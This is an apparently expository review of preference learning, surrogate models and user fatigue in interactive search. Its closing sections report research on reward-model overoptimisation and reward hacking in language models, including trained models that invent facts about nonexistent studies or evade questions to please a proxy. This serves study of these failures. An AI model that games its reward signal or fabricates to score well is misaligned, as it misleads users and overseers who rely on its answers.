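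This can be very efficient. If eight networks are equally plausible and the program finds a pair that splits them four against four, one answer eliminates half of them. Three such answers leave only one network, and ten are enough to choose between 1,024. The calculation assumes that one of the networks is right, that an evenly splitting pair always exists and that the user never makes a mistake, since a careless answer would eliminate the correct network.

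In a companion study on pen-stroke drawings, *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations* (2006), Schmidt and Lipson report that they could model a user's preferences with fewer than ten prompts. Almost anyone would have the patience to answer so few, but the number of prompts doesn't show how much the user liked the final drawings.

The questions that best separate the models may also be unpleasant to answer. Two ugly drawings can make an informative pair, but Watanabe and colleagues' listeners saw no point in choosing between two clearly bad sounds. Hornby and Bongard's own system, TAU, also trains several networks, but it shows the user the designs that the networks rate best, so users see promising designs on every screen and can stop when they like one. But if all the networks underrate some kind of design, the user may never see it and so can't correct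 the error.

### Balancing likely winners against informative questions

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses comparisons to find a user's favourite candidate. It fits a model that estimates how good each candidate is and how uncertain that estimate is. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates have similar values. Its estimates are more certain near candidates the user has compared. A formula called an acquisition function then scores the possible comparisons, and the program shows the user the one with the highest score.

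In 2007 Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, used this approach to help artists adjust simulated materials without having to understand the settings. The program shows a pair of candidates, records the choice, updates its model and then looks for the candidate with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best one so far, counting it as zero whenever it would do worse:

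expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(d) + s × φ(d), where d = (m − b) ÷ s

Here m is the candidate's predicted value, s is the uncertainty (standard deviation) of the prediction and b is the estimated value of the best candidate so far. Φ(d) is the probability that the candidate beats the best one, and φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d.

Suppose the user's favourite striped picture so far has a value of 70, and the program could show one of three new pictures next. Picture A is a slightly brighter copy of the favourite. Picture B has much wider stripes, which the user has hardly seen. Picture C is very dark and unlike anything the user has seen, though the few dark pictures so far had low values.

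| Picture | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 98% | 2.0 |
| B | 66 | 15 | 39% | 4.2 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 2% | 0.2 |

A program that shows the best-looking picture would choose A, but it would learn almost nothing from the user's answer because it already predicts that A will win. A program that shows the picture with the most uncertain prediction would choose C, which is almost certain to lose. Expected improvement favours B, which will probably lose too, but could win by a lot and open up a new range of pictures to search.

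Brochu and colleagues compared expected improvement with a rule that always selects the most uncertain candidates, using simulated users and 50 questions per run. When two numbers described each candidate, expected improvement gave better results after 20 questions than the other rule did after 50. It also found the best candidate when there were four numbers. The other rule soon stopped improving because it used questions to model the user's whole preference, including how much they disliked candidates that no search would choose. Finding a favourite only requires the model to be accurate for the candidates the user likes most.

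When six numbers described each candidate, neither rule came close to the best candidate in 50 questions, although expected improvement did better. Brochu and colleagues thought that more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in real use. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) addresses the problem by adapting methods that search locally instead of across the whole range of candidates.

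The uncertainties also depend on the program's assumption about how quickly a user's preferences change from one candidate to the next. Brochu and colleagues first tried to learn this rate from the user's choices, but there were too few, so they set it by rules of thumb. If preferences actually change faster than the program assumes, it will treat guesses about unfamiliar candidates as near certainties and stop asking the user about them too soon.

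Even with good estimates, expected improvement can keep choosing candidates too close to the current favourite. González and colleagues propose duelling Thompson sampling to address this. The program draws at random one of the many possible preferences that fit the user's answers, finds the candidate that would be best under it, and uses that candidate in the next pair. The possible preferences vary widely at first, so the program tries very different candidates. As the user gives more answers, they become more alike, and the program concentrates on likely winners without a separate instruction to stop exploring.

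Choosing a good pair is harder than choosing a single candidate to score. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that the model's estimates remain quite uncertain even for candidates the user has compared, because a comparison measures neither candidate directly. According to *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), a widely used rule is to maximise the expected utility of the best option, which means choosing the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. In the example, pairing A with a near-identical picture gives an expected value of at most 72.6. Pairing A with B gives about 75.5 if the two estimates are independent, because B might be much better than predicted.

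The knowledge gradient instead calculates, for each possible pair, how much one more answer would be expected to improve the program's final recommendation. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found a way to calculate this exactly for comparisons, which researchers had thought impractical. Their method often beat existing rules on test problems, although they also describe a case that shows its limits.

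These rules assume that every question takes the same effort to answer, which is often unrealistic. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of someone looking for the best avocado toast, who has to make and eat every candidate. Ten comparisons require 20 toasts if both are new each time, but only 11 if each new toast is compared with the previous one. Sometimes the program can also use direct measurements. For example, an engineer may know from experience which of two designs should be stronger, but could also build and test them. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) weighs the value of each source of information against the resources it requires, so that the program asks the expert when answers take little effort and relies on measurements when answers take a lot of effort or are unreliable. This works because the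 engineer's opinion is evidence about something measurable, unlike a listener's opinion of a melody.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the same approach to reduce the number of comparisons people make when they train AI systems.

### When the user's answers change

A program that avoids repeating questions relies on the user's earlier answers still being true. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, found that people's preferences changed easily while they interacted with a robot whose behaviour was evolving. Their system was meant to keep users interested, which may encourage changes of taste more than a task with a fixed target, such as reconstructing a face. But Goldberg and colleagues also warn in their patent that a user's criteria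 may stay the same for a short time and then drift.

Like Lee and Cho, Suga and colleagues asked users to rate only representative candidates, and found that the population stayed diverse. Diversity is especially useful when a user's tastes change. If a population has converged on blue designs, a user who begins to prefer yellow has no yellow designs to choose, and the program cannot detect the change.

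The model also has to stop relying on outdated answers. The active interactive genetic algorithm deletes the oldest answer when it finds a cycle in the user's preferences, but this removes only one of the answers that may be out of date. If the user preferred blue in ten comparisons and one of them creates a cycle, the other nine remain. A user can also change their mind without creating a cycle, because the program may never compare the new favourites with the old ones. Goldberg and colleagues suggest the program could also give conflicting answers less weight.

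Another option is to give every answer less weight as it gets older. Suppose a user chooses blue ten times and then yellow three times. If all the answers count equally, blue leads ten to three, and the model will keep recommending blue until the user has chosen yellow more than ten times. If each answer counts 80 per cent as much as the one after it, the three yellow answers have a combined weight of 2.44 and the ten blue ones 2.29, so the model slightly favours yellow. If each answer counts half as much as the next, a single yellow choice outweighs all ten blue ones. The program would then adapt at once to a real change of taste, but it would react just as strongly to an accidental click.

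The balance may be hard to see in a program's settings. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Adapting Models of Visual Aesthetics for Personalized Content Creation*, evolved spaceships for a computer game with a model that gave a weight to each of seven visual properties, such as symmetry and jaggedness. After the user picks a favourite from the screen, the program changes each weight by:

change = 0.01 × (score of the chosen ship − average score of the others)

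It repeats this until the chosen ship ranks first or the gap between that ship and the top-ranked one starts to grow, then makes another 100 updates. Finally, it rescales the weights so that their sizes add up to 1. Because each update starts from the existing weights, the model retains some information about earlier choices.

Even with a step of 0.01, the 100 extra updates can change the weights a lot. Suppose all seven weights start equal, at about 0.14, and the user picks a ship that already ranks first. Its symmetry score is 0.9, while the others average 0.5, and it is otherwise no different from them. The extra updates add 0.4 to the weight for symmetry, which becomes 0.39 after rescaling, while the other six weights fall to 0.10. One click has nearly tripled the weight for symmetry, even though the user may have picked the ship for some quality that the model doesn't measure.

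Users can also reject every ship on the screen. Liapis and colleagues take this to mean that the model is badly wrong but the user can't say how, so the program moves the weights closer to zero and shows less specialised ships. This option is useful because forcing users to choose the least bad ship would train the model on a preference they don't have.

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, point out that any preference model updated after each choice can fit the latest preference too closely or not closely enough. Such a model also gives users less immediate control, because their choice affects the next screen only through the model. Their program instead works without a preference model. It arranges floor plans on a map by properties such as how compact the rooms are, and shows the user four plans from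 a small window of the map. When the user picks one, the window moves to that plan and the program breeds new plans from those inside it.

With simulated users, this search explored less of the map than an unrestricted one but found plans closer to the users' tastes. When the user's preferences change, the next click redirects the search immediately, and the program keeps the plans it found earlier in case the user returns to them. But the latest click alone decides where the search goes next, so a careless choice also moves the window. The program uses nothing from earlier choices except the plans they led to, and it has no model to judge thousands of candidates while the user is away.

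A program that keeps a model of the user's preferences could repeat an old question to check whether those preferences have really changed. If a user who once preferred a blue design to a yellow one now picks the yellow one, and does so again a few screens later, the program can reasonably give less weight to the older answers about colour. Repeating a question is most useful when a surprising answer would greatly change what the program shows next.

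## Evidence from simulated users and from real people

Much of the evidence for surrogate models comes from simulated users, and it mostly shows that a search needed fewer answers from the user when it had a surrogate. Real people also care about how tiring the session was and whether they like the result, and reducing the number of answers may not help with either.

### Four measures of success

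Researchers can measure how well a surrogate predicts users' judgments, how many judgments it saves, how tired users feel, and how highly they rate the final result. Many papers report one or two of these measures as evidence for the others. For example, Sun, Chen and colleagues tested a surrogate on a mathematical function and on fashion design. They report that it predicted users' evaluations better than other models and helped the search find the best designs faster, but users may not find a faster search less tiring.

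A surrogate can also be accurate overall and still give poor results. For example, a surrogate that is right about 90 dresses out of 100 can't find the one the user would like best if the ten it gets wrong are the user's favourites. Asking the user for fewer judgments may not reduce fatigue either, because a model that takes over the easy comparisons, as in Watanabe and colleagues' simulation, leaves the user with the hard ones.

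Prediction is the easiest of the four to measure, because it needs only answers users have already given. Researchers have to ask people how tired they are. Recent studies often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It measures workload, which is close to fatigue but not the same. For example, choosing between similar melodies for an hour may take little effort but still be very boring.

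Takagi stressed in 2001 that researchers needed statistical tests with people, even for artistic uses. *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, which covers the two decades that followed, sorts the field into five directions: algorithms, improvements to them, problems with several objectives, studies of human perception, and applications. It does not list evaluation with users as a separate direction.

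### How researchers build a simulated user

Takagi (2008) explains in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* how to turn an ordinary fitness function into a simulated user. The program finds the best and worst candidates in the current generation, divides the range between their fitness values into, say, five equal parts, and scores each candidate by the part its value falls in. A candidate with a hidden value of 52 scores 4 out of 5 if the generation's values run from 20 to 70, but only 1 if they run from 50 to 100 a few generations later.

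The simulated user's standard therefore rises during the search, as a real user's does. Takagi reports that user models learned better when the program corrected for this rising standard by repeating a candidate from the previous generation, although errors built up with each correction.

For the hidden function itself, Pei and Takagi recommend a Gaussian mixture, which adds together several smooth hills. Each hill has a centre, a height and a width. If a single number describes each candidate, the formula is:

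value = sum over all hills of height × e^(−(distance from centre ÷ width)² ÷ 2)

A hill with a height of 4.1 and a width of 1 contributes 4.1 at its centre, 2.5 one unit away and 0.6 two units away. Pei and Takagi's example has four overlapping hills and describes each candidate with up to ten numbers. Researchers can make the task harder or easier by changing the heights and widths.

Pei and Takagi use several hills because quite different candidates can satisfy a user equally well. They also want the overall landscape to lead towards one broad region, because real users often find something satisfactory within a few generations. This design makes the simulated user fairly easy to satisfy. But real sessions can also be short because people give up, so a short session doesn't show that a user's preferences are simple.

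Most simulated users also need some noise, since people make mistakes. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated people who teach a robot by ranking four of its movements. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two candidates, in which the chance of ranking a movement first is e^value divided by the sum of e^value for all four. If the values are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the best movement comes first about 61 per cent of the time. The same rule then fills second place from the remaining three, and so on. Dennler and colleagues also built this rule into the programs that learn from the rankings, so the simulated users probably fit it better than real people would.

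Language models can also simulate users. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots adapted to individual people, ran simulations alongside its work with human participants to test whether simulated users could replace people. It gave GPT-4o a real participant's demographic details and description of their values. One version of this simulated user ranked four conversations that the participant had actually had. Another held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them, which is harder but closer to what the participant did.

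A simulated user's hidden function stays the same from the first judgment to the 600th. A real user may be bored by then, or may have started judging by stripes they didn't notice in the first fifty pictures. Researchers can program the noise to grow or the function's peaks to move, but they would need data from long sessions with people to choose a realistic rate.

Simulated users that consist only of a hidden preference function also leave out skill, so they cannot show whether a program helps novices more than experts. Takagi's 2001 survey describes a program for lighting 3-D scenes that significantly helped people with little or no experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights by hand.

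### What simulations do well

Simulated users make very large experiments practical. Dennler and colleagues tested three methods on tasks of four sizes, with 100 simulated users who each made 30 rankings per method and task. That is 36,000 rankings, which would take people 200 hours at 20 seconds each. A simulation also lets researchers compare what a model has learned with the simulated user's true preference, whereas with real people they can only compare it with further answers that are just as unreliable.

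Repeated runs also make small differences easier to detect. Pei and Takagi write that researchers usually compare two algorithms with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and several with the Friedman test. Both tests check whether the algorithms differ more consistently than chance would explain, and a study with a handful of participants can usually confirm only large differences. Simulation also helps researchers reject bad ideas, since there is little reason to try a surrogate on people if it can't reduce the number of judgments needed from a simulated user who is consistent and never gets tired.

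Simulations can predict tiredness when its causes are well understood. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026) used a simulated body to estimate how much effort three virtual-reality layouts would require. People who tried the layouts ranked them in the same order for fatigue. But this fatigue came from physical exertion, which can be calculated with a model of the body. Predicting fatigue in someone judging melodies would require a model of attention and boredom.

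### Ordering the display by predicted score

Ohsaki and Takagi used predictions to make judging easier, but users still judged every face. Their program sorted each generation's 20 faces by predicted score before showing them, so that users could compare each face with neighbours of similar quality. They reasoned that even a rough order might help.

The program predicted each face's score from the user's ratings of the previous generation, giving more weight to similar faces. In simulation, the correlation between the predicted order and the simulated user's order averaged 0.561, significantly higher than the 0.434 for the order in which the program had bred the faces. A neural network also beat this unsorted order, though by less, and did best when trained on only the last generation.

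Sixteen people then used the program for five generations, each looking for a different target face. The correlation between the predicted order and their own order was 0.487, compared with 0.493 for the unsorted faces, so the predictions had made no difference.

The simulation had been too favourable because the simulated user and the program measured similarity in the same way. The simulated user scored each face by its distance from the target across 18 numbers, such as the width of the mouth and the angle of the eyebrows. Real people gave some features much more weight than others. Ohsaki and Takagi found that eyebrows and mouths changed the impression of a face far more than noses did.

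A few days later, the same 16 people compared the sorted and unsorted displays. Both versions showed the faces recorded in the first test, regardless of the scores people now gave, so the only difference was the order. Participants thought they were running a real search. They noticed no significant difference in the order of the faces or in how easy the program was to use.

The predicted order was no better than the unsorted one, so this result doesn't show that sorting is useless. When Takagi and colleagues sorted faces by rough scores that users had just given, users found it easier to fine-tune their ratings. But people may not need a complete order. Many of Ohsaki and Takagi's participants said they first divided the faces into groups, such as similar and dissimilar to the target, and then looked at the details.

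Takagi's 2001 survey describes another surrogate, which fits a smooth surface with a single peak to the scores so far and adds the candidate at the peak to the population. On seven mathematical test functions, this significantly sped up the search in the early generations, which matter most to users. But people who drew faces with it reported no significant drop in fatigue. A faster search may only make a session less tiring if users stop sooner, and they may prefer to continue for a better face.

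### Differences between users in micromachine design

Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested predictors of the user's scores for designs of a micromachine with a vibrating mass. One predictor was a fuzzy system of four simple rules, which use graded categories such as "fairly large" instead of sharp limits. It was correct 77 per cent of the time on average, which the researchers equate with 51 per cent less human effort.

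Because the effort figure is based on the predictions, it isn't separate evidence that people felt less tired. The saving in practice also depends on how users deal with mistakes. At 77 per cent accuracy, four or five designs in a generation of 20 would have the wrong score, and a user who wanted to correct them would first have to look at all 20.

The researchers also trained four classifiers: nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a boosted decision tree and a support vector machine. These did well in validation tests but worse on data from new users, because people scored the designs so differently.

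Four fuzzy rules can't capture every difference between users either, but they contain few details that could be wrong. Pei and Takagi add that a fuzzy model can start predicting in the first generation, because researchers prepare it before the session.

Whether one person's scores can help predict another's depends on the task. Henmi and colleagues, who used models of earlier users to speed up a search, also devised a way to check beforehand whether such models would help. According to Takagi's 2008 paper, small preliminary tests indicated that they would for micromachines and 3-D lighting, but not for logos, which people choose by personal taste. The classifiers' failure on micromachines doesn't contradict this, because Henmi and colleagues' program needs only one earlier user with similar scores, not a model that suits everyone.

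In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reduced Human Fatigue Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Micromachine Design*, Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues had 13 users supervise an otherwise automatic search by judging only some of the generations. The resulting designs were significantly better than those from the automatic search alone. This shows that occasional human judgments can improve the designs, but not that they tire users less than judging every generation.

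### Accurate models and satisfied users

A model that predicts a user's choices well may not give the user a better result. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, evolved formulas that estimated house prices or classified credit applications. The formulas had to be accurate and easy to interpret. People differ in which formulas they find easy to interpret, so a neural network learned this for each user from their choices between two formulas.

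Sixty-one engineering students took part in runs of about ten minutes. In roughly half of the runs, the student made at least 100 choices. The search bred 256 formulas per generation for 50 generations, so the network evaluated far more formulas than the student did. The network rarely mispredicted the student's next choice, but some choices may have been easy to predict because the program could pair a long formula with a very short one.

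At the end, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that didn't use their choices. Some of those searches favoured short formulas, and others used a general measure of readability based on a survey of other people. The students didn't know which formula came from which search.

The students had almost no preference when the formulas were simple. When the formulas were more complex, the students mostly preferred those from their own run, by 10 to 20 per cent. But on the credit data they preferred those from the searches for short formulas, by about 7 per cent. Virgolin and colleagues describe the overall advantage as marginal.

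The students may have been too alike for a personal model to help much. On average, networks trained by different students ranked formulas more like one another than like either general measure. Virgolin and colleagues also hadn't told the students what the variables meant, so the students could judge a formula only by its appearance. The researchers expect personal models to have a larger advantage with experts who know the subject.

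*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024) extended work on the same system, using simulated users first and then real people. The researchers tested whether the network could learn the simulated users' preferences, then varied the simulated feedback to see how it changed the formulas. Finally, they asked people whether they preferred formulas evolved with or without their involvement.

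Dennler and colleagues found that people may dislike the method that learns their preferences most accurately. They compared three ways of choosing robot movements for a person to rank. The information-gain method chooses the movements whose ranking would give the most information about the person's preferences. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws new movements at random around a central point, which shifts towards those the person ranks highly. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many movements in the same way, groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so that the movements are easier to tell apart.

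The table compares the methods' accuracy on a simulated driving task with ratings from people who used them to teach robots. An accuracy of 1 would be a perfect match with the hidden preference. The ratings are from an earlier paper on the same method, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024). Overall preference runs from 0, if everyone ranked the method last, to 2, if everyone ranked it first.

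| Method | Accuracy in simulation | Ease of use | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.948 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 0.928 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.933 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

Information gain was also the most accurate method in simulations of landing a spacecraft and designing a robot's face and voice, but people liked it least on average. People have to rank movements that the program currently rates as equally good, because their answer breaks the tie. As the program's estimate improves, the person increasingly finds these movements mediocre too, and so sees no progress even though the program learns from every answer.

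People found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, though not significantly easier than information gain. They also noticed more change in the robot's behaviour with CMA-ES-IG than with either other method.

In the simulations, Dennler and colleagues also measured how well the movements shown matched the simulated user's hidden preference, and CMA-ES-IG did best on this measure in every task. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have picked information gain for these tasks, but the quality of the movements shown could explain why people might prefer another method.

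### Workload in recent user studies

Several recent studies measure workload in programs that learn preferences without evolutionary search. *SPHERE* (2026) tested a system that adapts virtual rooms to a user's taste, with a total of 42 people in two groups. Those who used the adaptive version rated its usability at 78.3 out of 100, significantly higher than the baseline's 73.2, and also gave it higher ratings for saving time. They reported less effort and physical demand, but their overall workload was only slightly lower (2.89 against 3.10), and that difference was not significant (p = 0.185). Reporting only usability, or only effort and physical demand, would make the results look more favourable.

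Reducing the workload can also make users feel less in control. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) had 12 designers try two versions of a program that optimises designs. Workload was significantly lower when they could use ordinary language, and eight of the 12 preferred this version, but the designers generally felt more in control with the other version.

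The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), in which people with paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot and expressed their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took just over four minutes on average, and feedback in ordinary language took just over six. Choosing between pairs caused severe fatigue, and participants had made only about 41 choices, or one every 44 seconds, when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. The students in Miyazaki and colleagues' study each made 600 choices, so the number of comparisons a person can manage depends heavily on the person and on what they are comparing.

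One participant used ordinary language straight after the paired comparisons and was still so tired from them that the workload score for the easier method rose. The researchers had randomised the order of the methods, which stops this carried-over tiredness from always favouring the same method but doesn't remove it. In a small study, one exhausted person can noticeably change an average. Longer breaks or separate days would help, as would using a different group for each method, though that requires more people.

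*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) shows how one study can keep different measures separate. Each participant chooses between two vibrations 40 times, and the program records each choice and the participant's confidence in it. Participants also create their three favourite vibrations by hand, which the researchers can compare with the program's final recommendation. Separate questionnaires cover workload and user experience. But everyone makes 40 choices, so finding out how many judgments the program saves would require another version in which people could stop as soon as they were satisfied.

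## What happens when search optimises a preference model hard

Even a surrogate that is accurate on average overrates some candidates, and a larger search finds and keeps more of them. Suppose a model scores striped pictures almost perfectly but gives its highest scores to one ugly kind that makes up one picture in every thousand. If the user rates 100 random pictures to test the model, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is of that kind, so the model looks excellent. A search through 25,000 pictures will find about 25 of them and rank them first. Researchers call it overoptimisation when a search keeps raising a surrogate's score after the results have stopped improving in the user's own judgment.

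*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a model's accuracy matters among the best candidates, not overall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) checks whether the top of a model's ranking matches true quality, and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. For this check, the user has to judge the candidates with the highest predicted scores, because a random sample contains very few of them.

### 200 judgments or 25,000 predictions

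In the simplest case, we can calculate how accurate a model must be for a larger search to be worthwhile. Measure both predicted and true quality in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are jointly normal, with correlation *r*. Then:

true quality = *r* × predicted score + error

The error averages zero and is independent of the predicted score. The search chooses by predicted score alone, so the error of the chosen candidate also averages zero. If m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, then:

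expected true quality of the top prediction among N = *r* × m(N)

GP-Music provides realistic numbers, since a person made 200 ratings and a network made 25,000 in its largest search. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m(200) as 2.746. For m(25,000), one of its formulas gives 4.06 and a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 4.08. A user who judges 200 candidates directly can therefore expect the best to be about 2.75 standard deviations above average, while the model's top choice among 25,000 will be about 4.07 × *r* standard deviations above average. The larger search does better only if *r* exceeds 2.75 ÷ 4.07, or about 0.675.

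| Correlation *r* | True quality of the model's top choice among 25,000 | Direct judgments needed for the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 0.675 | 2.75 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | about 1,050 |

More searching is a poor substitute for a better model, because m(N) grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it never exceeds the square root of 2 × ln N. Judging 125 times as many candidates raises it by only 48 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the model would need to score nearly 30 million candidates to match 200 direct judgments.

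GP-Music's average error of about 7 points out of 100 isn't enough to determine whether its network passes the correlation threshold of 0.675. If the errors were normally distributed, the correlation would be about 0.93 for ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.44 for ratings with a standard deviation of 10.

The calculation assumes the user's judgments are exact. If they correlate at 0.9 with what the user wants, the threshold falls to about 0.61. It also treats the candidates as independent random draws, whereas an evolutionary search copies some candidates and breeds the rest from earlier winners. Finally, it assumes the model's errors are equally large for all candidates.

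Under these assumptions, a larger search never makes the expected result worse as long as *r* is positive, but it does make the predicted score increasingly optimistic. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance. A candidate that scores 20 points above average is then only about 10 points above average in true quality, and the other 10 points are noise.

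### How a higher score can mean a worse result

A model's errors usually grow as the search moves away from the candidates the user has judged. Suppose a user likes pictures with a brightness of 0.6 best, but has only rated pictures at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and gave the brighter ones higher ratings. The program fits a straight line to these ratings.

| Brightness | Predicted rating | True rating |
|---|---|---|
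| 0.2 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 121 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 151 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 181 | 60 |

The line's predictions are within two points of the user's ratings for every picture the user rated. When the search follows the line from 0.4 to 0.6, the true rating rises from 90 to 100. Each step beyond 0.6 raises the prediction but lowers the true rating, until the picture with the highest predicted rating is no better than the worst one the user rated.

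*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly what happens in a small artificial problem when a program draws *n* outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. One of its two scoring models overrates some rare, poor outputs. The expected true reward starts at 0.31 and rises to about 0.68 as *n* grows, because the model scores most outputs accurately. As *n* grows further, the draws nearly always include the worst of the overrated outputs, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. The other model overrates an output that is already common, so its results get worse from the start.

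### The measured version in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, which are surrogates that learn from comparisons between answers and then score new ones. Human judges would have been too expensive to use for measuring true quality at every stage, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers for the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

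They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model step by step so that it produces answers with higher scores. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model's answers, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to:

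- best-of-*n*: *d* × (α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so reaching zero can take a very large *n*. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear at about 50 billion, though nobody has tested the formula that far.

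Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can both move much further from their starting points because each step builds on the last. Breeding from the brightest picture in each generation will soon produce one with a brightness of 1, which may never appear among 25,000 pictures drawn at random.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent normal noise can't explain it, because true quality would then keep rising with the score. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peaks, and training on more comparisons also helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. One user can provide far fewer than that in an interactive session, although a surrogate for pictures described by three numbers has much less to learn.

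The size of the language model that produced the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold model is also a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. An answer that only looks right could score well with both the proxy and a human judge.

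### Later results

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them well. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, and that judges with better reasoning aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

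Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore increases the square-root term by only about 41 per cent. This rule fitted significantly better than a plain logarithm for the two larger proxies, but only slightly better for the smallest.

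Their theory also suggests how far to search. The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so in best-of-*n* the number of candidates should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. But the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, so a picture surrogate could do better if the user tends to like similar pictures.

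True quality doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from their original answers. The gold score, here the average of two gold models, levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, between 41 and 66 per cent of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, and found that the gold score fell more when they loosened it.

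A plateau in the average can still hide serious failures. Two of the proxies each predicted 79.8 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. One gave high scores to confident details, and the language models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. The other gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent. Language models trained with it invented far less but often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. One of these models left 67 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and another left 98 per cent. A researcher who knew only the proxies' accuracy couldn't have predicted either failure.

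In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong language models compared a model's medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they followed the written criteria used in training, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The criteria left out important faults, so applying them more accurately would not have fixed this.

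Most of these studies use a model in place of human judges. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict from human ratings how much a small amount of optimisation will improve answers. It tested these predictions up to a distance of 0.10 from the original answers. Choosing the better of two answers typically gives a distance of 0.17 to 0.19, which is outside that range. Ratings of ordinary answers may therefore reveal little about a search through thousands of answers.

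### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop before the result gets worse. The surrogate's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. The program could save its best candidate every few generations and ask the user to compare the saved candidates. In the brightness example, the user would prefer the picture at 0.6 to those at 0.4 and 0.8, and the program could return to it. This takes only a few judgments, though the user might choose a later picture by mistake if it looks similar to the best one.

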